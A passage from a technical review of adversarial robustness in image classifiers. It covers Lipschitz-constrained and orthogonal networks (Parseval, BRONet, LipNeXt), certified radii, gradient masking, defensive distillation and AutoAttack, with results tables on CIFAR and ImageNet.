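whose gain is at most α + (1 − α) = 1. The network learns the two weights, which must be non-negative and add up to 1. If an update makes them 0.9 and 0.3, the algorithm replaces them with the closest valid pair, 0.8 and 0.2.

The last layer is exempt from these constraints and is regularized only by weight decay. The Lipschitz constant of the whole network can therefore exceed 1, even if every hidden layer stays within its limit.

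### Results under a one-step attack

Cisse and colleagues tested wide residual networks, which have fewer but wider layers than standard residual networks. The only attack was FGSM. They measured its strength by the signal-to-noise ratio,

20 log₁₀(length of the image / length of the change),

so a lower number means a stronger attack. For the adversarially trained networks, they replaced half of each batch with one-step adversarial examples.

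| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 50 | At 45 | At 40 | At 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 85.97% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 90.40% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 95.49% | 91.17% | 88.90% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 96.08% | 92.51% | 90.05% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 57.27% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
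| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 66.41% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 79.23% | 67.06% | 62.53% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.19% | 73.41% | 67.16% | 58.86% | 39.56% |

At a ratio of 33, the image is about 45 times as long as the change. FGSM changes every value by the same amount, so that amount is 1/45 of the image's root-mean-square value. Cisse and colleagues normalized the CIFAR images, so the size of the change in pixels depends on whether they calculated the ratio before or after normalizing. If they used normalized images with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one unit corresponds to 0.25 on the original scale from 0 to 1, each value changes by about 0.0056, or 1.4/255. If they used the original pixels, with a typical root-mean-square value of 0.53, the change is about 3/255. Even the strongest attack in the table was therefore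 less than half the usual size of 8/255.

Parseval training helped most on CIFAR-100, where robust accuracy at a ratio of 40 rose by almost 11 percentage points. It also beat adversarial training against the two weakest attacks on both datasets. Adversarial training was much better against the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, it gained nearly 18 points over the ordinary network, while Parseval training gained less than 2.

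Cisse and colleagues recommend combining the two methods against larger changes, but their results do not consistently support this. On CIFAR-100 at a ratio of 33, the combination did worse than either method alone.

The weighted averages were important. A network with orthonormal rows but ordinary residual sums had 61.38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 33, which was lower than the ordinary network's accuracy, as one would expect if the sums let the gain grow from block to block.

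Unusually for a defense, Parseval training raised clean accuracy by 0.65 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.02 points on CIFAR-100. Cisse and colleagues' table shows accuracy falling from 98.38% to 98.13% on SVHN, although they write that it improved on all datasets. They also found that the networks trained faster, which they attribute to the well-conditioned weight matrices.

### Batch normalization and a loose constraint

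Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, argue that Parseval training does not strictly enforce its Lipschitz constraint because β is very small and the method ignores batch normalization. A batch normalization layer subtracts each channel's average from its values, divides them by the channel's standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and the factor is 1, the layer magnifies every change fivefold. It can therefore undo the effect of both the orthonormal rows and the rescaling of the convolutions.

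The original analysis covers linear, convolutional, summing and activation layers, but not batch normalization. Cisse and colleagues mention batch normalization only when describing their ordinary networks, so it is unclear how far this omission affects their own Parseval networks. It certainly affects the version that Lassance and colleagues trained, which had batch normalization before nearly every convolution.

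Lassance and colleagues also point out that Parseval training does not stop the training loss from going to zero. Some training images of different classes are close together, and a network can give them completely different outputs only if it is steep between them. In the max norm, fitting the training labels exactly would require a Lipschitz constant above about 4. This is good evidence that the whole network is steep, but it does not show that the hidden layers violate their limits. The last layer could produce the steepness alone, because Parseval training does not constrain it.

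Lassance (2020), in *Graphs for deep learning representations*, tested Parseval training with a stronger attack. The attack used 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 0.01 (a signal-to-noise ratio of about 33) on an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. The ordinary network classified 1.18% of the images correctly and the Parseval network 1.72%. The apparent robustness at this attack size therefore almost entirely disappeared under a multi-step attack.

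Lassance's retest differed from the original experiment in using a smaller network, no data augmentation, a larger β of 0.01 and fixed weights of 0.5 wherever two branches met. The larger β and the fixed weights should have helped constrain the gain, although batch normalization worked against this.

Parseval training still helped somewhat in easier tests. When Lassance generated FGSM examples on a third network and tested both networks on them, the Parseval network classified 68.2% correctly and the ordinary one 61.5%. Misleading gradients in the Parseval network cannot explain the difference, because both networks received the same examples. On CIFAR-100, Parseval training raised accuracy under FGSM at a ratio of about 33 from 20.5% to 22.0%, a much smaller gain than in the original experiments.

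### Controlling distances between classes

The third network in that transfer test used a method from *Laplacian Networks* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2018). At each layer, this method measures how similar the training examples in a batch are to one another. It adds up the similarities between examples of different classes and penalizes any large change in this sum from one layer to the next. The name comes from the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the connections in a graph, which here links similar examples.

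Parseval training limits how much a layer can increase the distance between any two inputs. The Laplacian penalty considers only training examples of different classes, and it discourages a layer from moving them closer together or farther apart. It applies to a sum over many pairs, so it gives no guarantee for any single pair.

In Lassance's PGD test, the Laplacian network reached 5.2% accuracy, and a network trained with both methods reached 5.6%. Both gains were larger than Parseval training's alone, but all the networks still failed on more than nine images out of ten. Under DeepFool, the Laplacian network's median distance was 50% larger than the ordinary network's and 12% larger than the Parseval network's, which implies that Parseval training increased it by about a third. The Laplacian penalty raised the clean error from 11.9% to 13.2%, while Parseval training lowered it to about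 10%.

### Making every layer strictly nonexpansive

Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, enforce the limit that Parseval training only encourages. They compute the largest row sum of absolute values for both WWᵀ and WᵀW, and use the smaller result as an upper bound on the squared spectral norm of W. Dividing W by the square root of this bound guarantees a gain of at most 1.

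Suppose a layer has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). WWᵀ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere, so both of its row sums are 1.6. The largest row sum of WᵀW is 1.84. The bound is the smaller value, 1.6, so the layer's weights must be divided by its square root, about 1.26. This scaling keeps the angle between the rows, whereas Parseval training would turn them until they were perpendicular. If the rows are already orthonormal, the bound is 1 and the weights don't change, so a Parseval layer is a special case.

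A strict limit on gain makes large margins harder to achieve, so Qian and Wegman changed other parts of the network to preserve distances. An ordinary ReLU erases the differences between negative inputs, so their two-sided version has a second output for the negative part. They also replaced max-pooling with the L2 norm of the values in each patch and added a loss term that rewards large margins.

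The ablation results on MNIST suggest that all three changes matter. Under attacks with 1,000 steps and L2 changes of up to 3, the full network had a robust accuracy of 20.3%. This fell to 8.9% without the margin term, 9.9% without the new pooling, and 15.1% without the two-sided ReLU. Parseval networks lack all three changes, but Qian and Wegman could not obtain one to test, so they offer these results only as a rough guide to how it would compare.

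On CIFAR-10, they allowed L2 changes of up to 1.5, roughly the length of a change of 7/255 in every value.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 100 steps | Robust accuracy, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| L2-nonexpansive | 79.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% |
| L2-nonexpansive with adversarial training | 77.2% | 20.8% | 20.4% |

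The robust accuracy of the nonexpansive networks hardly fell as the attack took more steps, which suggests that the attack was not just missing nearby adversarial examples. The comparison with Mądry and colleagues' network somewhat favors the nonexpansive networks, because Mądry and colleagues had trained theirs against max-norm attacks. Qian and Wegman consider the robustness reported for Parseval networks much weaker than that of adversarially trained networks.

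On CIFAR-10, the nonexpansive network's clean accuracy was 17 points below the best Parseval network's, although the two differ in architecture as well as in how strictly they limit the gain. In *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, Lassance and colleagues compared all these methods on images with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and fog.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Increase in points |
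|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 31.6% | 19.7 |
| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% | 20.3 |
| Laplacian | 13.2% | 31.3% | 18.1 |
| L2-nonexpansive | 20.9% | 28.5% | 7.6 |
| PGD adversarial training | 12.8% | 18.8% | 6.0 |

The Parseval network made fewer errors on corrupted images than the ordinary network only because it made fewer errors on clean images to begin with. Corruption harmed it slightly more. Lassance and colleagues warn that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the last two networks came from other research groups and differed in size, architecture and training data augmentation.

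### Limiting only the largest singular value

Cisse and colleagues had chosen orthonormal rows partly because they thought it impractical to compute the largest singular value during training. In the same year, Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, showed that a rough estimate is cheap and good enough. They minimize

loss + (λ/2) Σ σ(W)²,

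where σ(W) is the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix and the sum runs over the layers. The gradient of one layer's term is λσuvᵀ, where v is the input direction that the layer stretches most and u is the corresponding output direction.

Power iteration finds these directions by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and Wᵀ. For example, a layer that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a spectral norm of 2. Multiplying the direction (0.71, 0.71) once gives (1.41, 0.71), whose length of 1.58 is the first estimate of that norm. Rescaling the result to length 1 before each further multiplication gives estimates of 1.84, 1.96 and 1.99. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so Yoshida and Miyato store the vector and run only one iteration per update.

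*Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) uses the same estimate to limit each layer's gain directly. It divides each weight matrix by its estimated spectral norm whenever the network uses the matrix, which keeps the gain at about 1. The method was designed for image-generating networks that are trained against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones.

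The following table compares one step of each method on a layer with singular values of 2, 1 and 0.5. The two penalties and the Parseval correction each have a strength of 0.1.

| Method | Resulting singular values |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1.8, 0.9, 0.45 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 1.8, 1, 0.5 |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Parseval correction | 1.4, 1, 0.54 |

Yoshida and Miyato prefer their penalty to weight decay because it does not shrink the smaller singular values, so the layer loses less information about its input. They left Gu and Rigazio's contractive penalty out of their experiments because it is similar to weight decay.

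They aimed to improve accuracy on new data and did not test robust accuracy. With large batches of 4,096 images, the spectral norm penalty gave the best clean accuracy on all four combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, it reached 88.5%, compared with 86.3% for weight decay. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better on both CIFAR-100 networks. These results agree with Cisse and colleagues' finding that limiting layer gains can improve clean accuracy, but they don't show that it makes a network harder to attack.

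For convolutions, Yoshida and Miyato compute the spectral norm of the matrix whose rows are the filters. This ignores the overlap between windows, so the true gain of a layer with 3 × 3 filters can be up to three times this norm. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) avoids this by running power iteration on the convolution itself, alternating between the convolution and its transpose. It combines spectral normalization with adversarial training and reports better test accuracy for several kinds of adversarial training.

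Parseval training and the spectral methods rely on estimates or gradual corrections, so a network's actual gain can exceed the intended limit. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) groups Parseval networks with other methods based on orthogonal weights. Later methods in this group build exactly orthogonal layers, which makes it possible to certify individual predictions.

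## When does a Lipschitz bound become a guarantee?

A Lipschitz bound can prove that no small change to a particular input will alter the network's prediction. The proof gives a distance, the certified radius, within which no attack can succeed. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, compute it for L2 changes as

certified radius = margin / (√2·L),

where L is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

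To see where the √2 comes from, suppose an input change of length r moves the vector of scores by a distance s, which is at most L·r by the definition of L. The gap between the predicted class and a rival shrinks most when the whole movement goes into their two scores, lowering the predicted class's score and raising the rival's by the same amount. Each score then changes by s/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2·s, which is at most √2·L·r. The prediction therefore cannot change while √2·L·r is less than the margin.

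For example, if a network with L = 1 gives three classes scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5/1.414 = 0.354. In the worst case, an input change of that length lowers the top score and raises the next one until both are 0.65. With the same scores and L = 10, the radius would be 0.035.

The certificate covers every change to the input within the radius, including those that no known attack would find. The certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least a stated size. This is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy at that size, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

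### A penalty without a measured bound

The formula needs a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. A soft penalty encourages a small constant but does not provide such a bound. Suppose a designer trains a 20-layer network with a penalty that pulls every layer's gain toward 1, and assumes that L is 1. If each gain actually settles at 1.14, the layers together could amplify a change by 1.14²⁰, or about 13.7. The radius in the example is then 0.026 instead of 0.354.

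The designer can still get a valid certificate by bounding each layer's gain after training and using 13.7 as L. Penalizing the Jacobian at the training images does not provide a bound that can be used this way.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness without a Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues measured the margin of an ordinary 56-layer residual network as they moved away from a CIFAR-10 image, and it fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 at the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

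### How loose is the product of layer norms?

Multiplying the layers' gains always gives a valid L, but on ordinary networks the result is far too large. For example, suppose one layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. The product of their gains is 100, but the two layers together return every input unchanged, so the smallest valid L is 1.

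Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect on the five convolutional layers of a trained AlexNet. They compared the product with two estimates from real photographs.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Product of the five layer gains | 2,510 |
| Steepest slope at any of 500 images | 1.44 |
| Largest ratio of output change to input change among a million random pairs of images | 0.0073 |

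The slope at an image can be calculated by removing the units that ReLU or max-pooling switched off, multiplying the remaining matrices and taking the largest singular value of the result. The product of the layer gains was about 1,700 times the steepest slope found this way. For GoogleNet, a deeper network, the product of the gains was about 10 trillion.

1.44 cannot serve as L in a certificate, because it comes from a sample and the function may be steeper elsewhere. The true constant lies between 1.44 and 2,510, so the product is too large by a factor of at most about 1,700. Zou and colleagues believe their sample came close to the maximum, but they did not search for the steepest inputs.

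The ratios between pairs of photographs were smaller than the slopes by about three orders of magnitude, according to Zou and colleagues, although their figures give a factor of about 200. Two random photographs are far apart, and the network is steep only over short distances, in a direction that varies from image to image. An attacker can exploit such a direction even if it hardly affects the average change between photographs. When Zou and colleagues moved each of 50 images along its steepest direction, changes of around 1% of the image's length were enough to alter AlexNet's prediction.

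Later work tightened the bounds by restricting them to a ball around one input. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, calculate how far each unit's sum can rise when the input stays within the ball. If the sum cannot become positive, the unit's output stays at zero, so they drop the unit from the calculation. If the sum is −1 at the original input and can rise to at most 1, the output rises by at most 1 while the sum rises by 2, so the unit's gain is at most 0.5 instead of 1. They then calculate how far the layer's output can move and use that distance as the ball's radius for the next layer.

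On AlexNet and VGG-16, another large convolutional network, this guaranteed a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example that was orders of magnitude larger than the global bound did. An earlier version of the method, in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (Avant and Morgansen, 2020), improved on the product most for small changes, because these can switch on fewer units. Both versions still multiply the layers' bounds, so they can overestimate the gain when successive layers stretch different directions.

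Depth alone does not make a network as steep as the product suggests. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves that the true constant of a very wide, untrained ReLU network without bias terms grows only in proportion to √(1 + ln(depth)). Going from 10 to 100 hidden layers increases this expression by 30%, whereas an earlier upper bound grew exponentially with depth. The result does not cover training, which can make a network much steeper.

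Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a general network is NP-hard, so no known method computes it efficiently for all networks. Designers of certified networks therefore choose architectures for which the product of the layers' gains is an accurate estimate. If every layer preserves all lengths, no layer stretches one direction more than another, and the product is exactly 1.

### Putting the bound into the loss

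A known L gives a valid radius, but that radius may be too small to be useful, so training must also produce large margins. Brau and colleagues describe a loss that Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced for this purpose in 2018, called Lipschitz-margin training. For a target radius ε, it subtracts √2·L·ε from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. This trains the network to classify each training image correctly even after the largest drop in margin that a change of length ε could cause.

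Suppose the correct class has a score of 2.0, its closest rival has 1.2, L is 2 and the target radius is 0.3. The loss subtracts 1.414 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.85 from the correct class's score, leaving 1.15. The network classifies the image correctly, but the reduced score is below the rival's 1.2, so the loss still produces a large gradient to widen the gap. The original gap of 0.8 gives a certified radius of 0.8/(1.414 × 2) = 0.283, just short of the target.

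When a program computes L from the weights, training can enlarge the radius by raising the margin or lowering L. Rescaling the scores can weaken an input-gradient or Jacobian penalty, but it doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies the margin and L by the same factor.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson proposed globally robust (GloRo) networks in 2021. These networks add a class that means "not certified", whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε. In the example this is 1.2 + 0.85 = 2.05, which exceeds 2.0, so the network does not certify the image. Ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes, including the added one, trains the network to be both correct and certifiable.

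A network with a small L cannot keep enlarging the margin of every image. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore reduces the loss on images that already have a large margin, so that training concentrates on the others. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.284, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy and 0.275 for cross-entropy with an added reward for large margins. The radii also varied less than with the added reward.

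All of these certificates depend on a correct L. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the norm and overestimates the radius. If the true norm is 2 and the estimate is 1.58, the radius is 27% too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the norm from above.

According to Brau and colleagues, Tobler and colleagues formally checked the reference program for GloRo networks and found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. The theorem was correct, but the program did not compute a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

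### Why ReLU wastes the allowed slope

The certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if the gap between the scores shrinks as fast as L allows all the way to the boundary. A network with L = 1 should therefore use its full permitted slope. ReLU makes this difficult because it blocks the gradient at every inactive unit. If half the units in each of ten layers are inactive and the gradient is spread evenly across each layer's units, its squared length halves at every layer, leaving about 3% of its original length. An ordinary network can compensate with larger weights, but bounding each layer's Lipschitz constant prevents this.

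Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed GroupSort in 2019 to avoid this loss. It divides a layer's units into small groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two, it turns (−1, 3) into (3, −1), while ReLU turns the same pair into (0, 3). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector and the length of the gradient.

The absolute value function shows how much this matters. A layer with gain 1 can turn a number x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). GroupSort reorders the pair as (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and a final layer with gain 1 subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. ReLU instead sets the negative value to zero, and the best the final layer can do is add the two values and divide by √2, which gives |x|/2, with half the slope the bound allows.

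Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitably bounded weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Their proof uses the max norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it does not carry over directly to the L2 norm. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb showed in 2025 that residual networks with ReLU and a Lipschitz constant of 1 can also approximate any such function.

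The linear layers can also make a network's slope smaller than its Lipschitz bound allows. Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value but may leave the others far below 1, which weakens gradients in those directions. *LipSSD* (2026), a Lipschitz-constrained network for detecting objects in images, therefore uses orthogonal convolutions, which keep all the singular values close to 1.

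### Building an orthogonal convolution

Parseval training only pushes the weights toward orthogonality. Lai and colleagues instead construct orthogonal weights directly from a matrix V that training can change freely. Their block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer uses

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ extracts the part of an input that lies in the span of V's columns. Subtracting this part twice reverses its sign and leaves the rest alone, so W is a reflection, as in a mirror, and preserves the length of every input.

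If V is the single column (1, 2), then VᵀV = 5 and W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). These rows have length 1 and are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. It stays orthogonal if training changes V to any other nonzero column. V must have fewer columns than rows, because a square V with independent columns would always give W = −I and leave nothing to learn.

A convolution takes more work, because making the filters orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. Lai and colleagues pad the image and the filters with zeros to the same size and apply a Fourier transform to both. At each frequency, the convolution then multiplies a vector, with one entry per channel, by a small matrix. They build that matrix from the transformed filters with the complex version of the formula above, then multiply. Finally, they reverse the Fourier transform and cut off the padding.

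The Fourier transform scales the norm by a fixed factor, which its inverse cancels. Each small matrix preserves the norm, so the whole convolution does too. Cutting off the padding can only reduce the output's norm, which slightly weakens the gradient but leaves the bound valid.

Earlier orthogonal convolutions relied on approximations. Skew orthogonal convolution cuts off an infinite series after a few terms, and layer-wise orthogonal training uses Newton's method to find a matrix square root. Lai and colleagues note that errors in either can push the gain above 1. The formula for their BRO layer needs no such approximation. But the layer is always a reflection, so a single one cannot represent a rotation, although two in a row can.

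*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) drops both the formula and the convolutions. It starts from orthogonal weight matrices and rotates them slightly at each training step, which keeps them orthogonal. An exact rotation requires a matrix exponential, but the steps are small enough that a few terms of its series suffice. For a rotation by 0.03 radians, the first three terms give a length error of about one part in ten million. Hu and colleagues remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data by resetting all the singular values to 1.

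LipNeXt combines information from neighboring pixels by shifting some channels by one pixel in each direction. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all lengths only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Shifts require almost no computation, which allowed the team to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

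### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In the CIFAR-10 results below, radii are L2 distances and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. BRONet is Lai and colleagues' network of BRO layers, and the Cayley network from 2021 uses an older formula for orthogonal layers. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Artificial images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
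|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

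These radii are small. An L2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, is roughly a twelfth of the L2 length of a change of 8/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly over the image, it changes each value by less than one brightness step. A certificate at this radius therefore does not cover the max-norm attacks that researchers most often use on CIFAR-10.

Much of the progress came from extra training data. Adding four million artificial images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points. Without artificial images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

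The choice of layer mattered less. When Lai and colleagues replaced the BRO layers with ordinary convolutions and included their estimated gains in the training loss, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 78.3% to 78.1%. A soft constraint can do nearly as well as exact orthogonality if the program also computes L, although these estimates came from power iteration and may be slightly too low.

Researchers report ImageNet results at radii of 36/255 and 1. Hu and colleagues trained a separate LipNeXt for each radius. LiResNet, an earlier network, uses a term in the loss to keep its gain low.

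| ImageNet network | Parameters | Artificial images | L2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when BRONet doesn't use artificial images but by only 0.5 points when it does, even though LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. Its advantage is clearer at a radius of 1, where the only comparison is with a much smaller network. Even at that radius, an attacker who spreads the change evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel image alters each value by less than one brightness step.

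*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) lists Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the best current methods for certifying robustness to L2 changes. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. It works with any classifier, but it needs many passes through the network, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. A Lipschitz network needs a single pass, and its guarantee is certain as long as L is a true upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

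LipNeXt speeds up training by using 16-bit numbers, which store only two or three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its bound holds therefore depends on rounding throughout the computation, which the theorem does not cover because it applies to exact real numbers.

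## Do the gains survive strong attacks?

Gradient penalties, Jacobian penalties and Parseval training do not provide a robustness certificate, so the evidence for them is accuracy under particular attacks. That accuracy can be far too high if the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. The cause usually suspected is gradient masking, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes as a lack of gradients that are useful for generating adversarial examples. The decision boundary can be as close to the input as it was without the defense, but an attack that follows the gradient doesn't reach it.

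Smoothness penalties shrink the gradient that FGSM and PGD follow, which raises the suspicion that the penalties' gains may not survive stronger attacks. A smaller gradient alone doesn't stop FGSM or PGD, because under a max-norm limit both use only the sign of each derivative. A gradient a thousand times smaller gives exactly the same step. The attacks fail if the derivatives are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which could happen if a penalized network became extremely confident. They also fail if the direction that raises the loss at the image stops raising it a short distance away, which could happen if the network were flat at the image and steep around it.

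### How defensive distillation stopped the attacks

Defensive distillation had the first problem. It uses a softmax that divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before exponentiating. The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same size at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. The developer sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

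Defensive distillation appeared to make a network smoother. Wiyatno and colleagues report that its designers found the Jacobian to be inversely proportional to the temperature. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that the designers reduced the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%, and the gradients used in the attack by a factor of 10³⁰.

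The gradients vanished because the scores grew. During training, the softmax divides the scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the sum of the absolute scores on MNIST averaged 482 in a distilled network and 5.8 in an ordinary one.

Suppose an ordinary network with two classes gives the correct class a logit lead of 5. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7%. With a lead of 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero, and the input gradient, which is proportional to it, also becomes zero.

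Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before taking the gradient and simplified how the saliency-map attack selects pixels. The attack's success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with an average of 36 changed pixels. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distillation, but the results show no sign that distillation added robustness.

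A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), varied the temperature T. The success rate of the older attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. The Carlini-Wagner attack, introduced in this paper, uses the scores instead of the probabilities. It succeeded on every image, and the average distance to an adversarial example did not depend on the temperature. Examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence also fooled the distilled network. FGSM kept failing even after the division by T, which remained unexplained.

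### Signs of masking

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, caused by operations without a useful derivative, by randomness, or by very deep computations in which the gradient vanishes or explodes. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. One of the other two defenses was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. A network trained this way still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under perturbations of up to about 8/255, and the attacks did not contradict the defense's original claims.

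The following comparisons can reveal masking.

| Comparison | Result if gradients are useful | Sign of masking |
|---|---|---|
| Many steps and one step | Many steps fool more images | One step fools more |
| White-box and black-box attacks | White-box attacks fool more images | Black-box attacks fool more |
| Gradient attack and random search | Random search finds nothing new | Random search succeeds where the gradient attack failed |
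| Small and large perturbation limits | The larger limit fools more images | Success hardly changes |
| No perturbation limit | Accuracy falls to zero | Some images survive |

The last comparison is especially useful because the right answer is known in advance. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an attacker can change each by up to 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. No classifier can then get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. If an attack with this much freedom leaves 40% accuracy, the attack has failed.

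Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, expanded these signs into a long checklist. A tester should double the number of attack steps to see whether the network misclassifies more images, and should also try an attack that uses no gradients and another that uses only the predicted label. Transferred examples should come from a network as similar as possible to the defended one. FGSM should never be the only attack. Above all, the tester should adapt the attack to the defense, as Carlini and Wagner did with the temperature.

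Passing the tests does not prove robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the five signs as conclusive, although the signs do not cover every case of gradient masking.

The early gradient penalties do not seem to have masked gradients in this way. Direct attacks on Ross and Doshi-Velez's networks worked better than attacks transferred from other networks, so the gradients were evidently useful to an attacker.

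### AutoAttack

Researchers used to choose their own attack settings, which made it easy to miss a weakness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addressed this with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it.

The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with large steps. At set intervals, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped increasing. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

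The second attack moves in the same way but replaces the cross-entropy loss with a ratio. Its basic form is

−(correct score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

For scores of 9, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, the ratio is −5/8. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so overconfidence cannot make this gradient vanish. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

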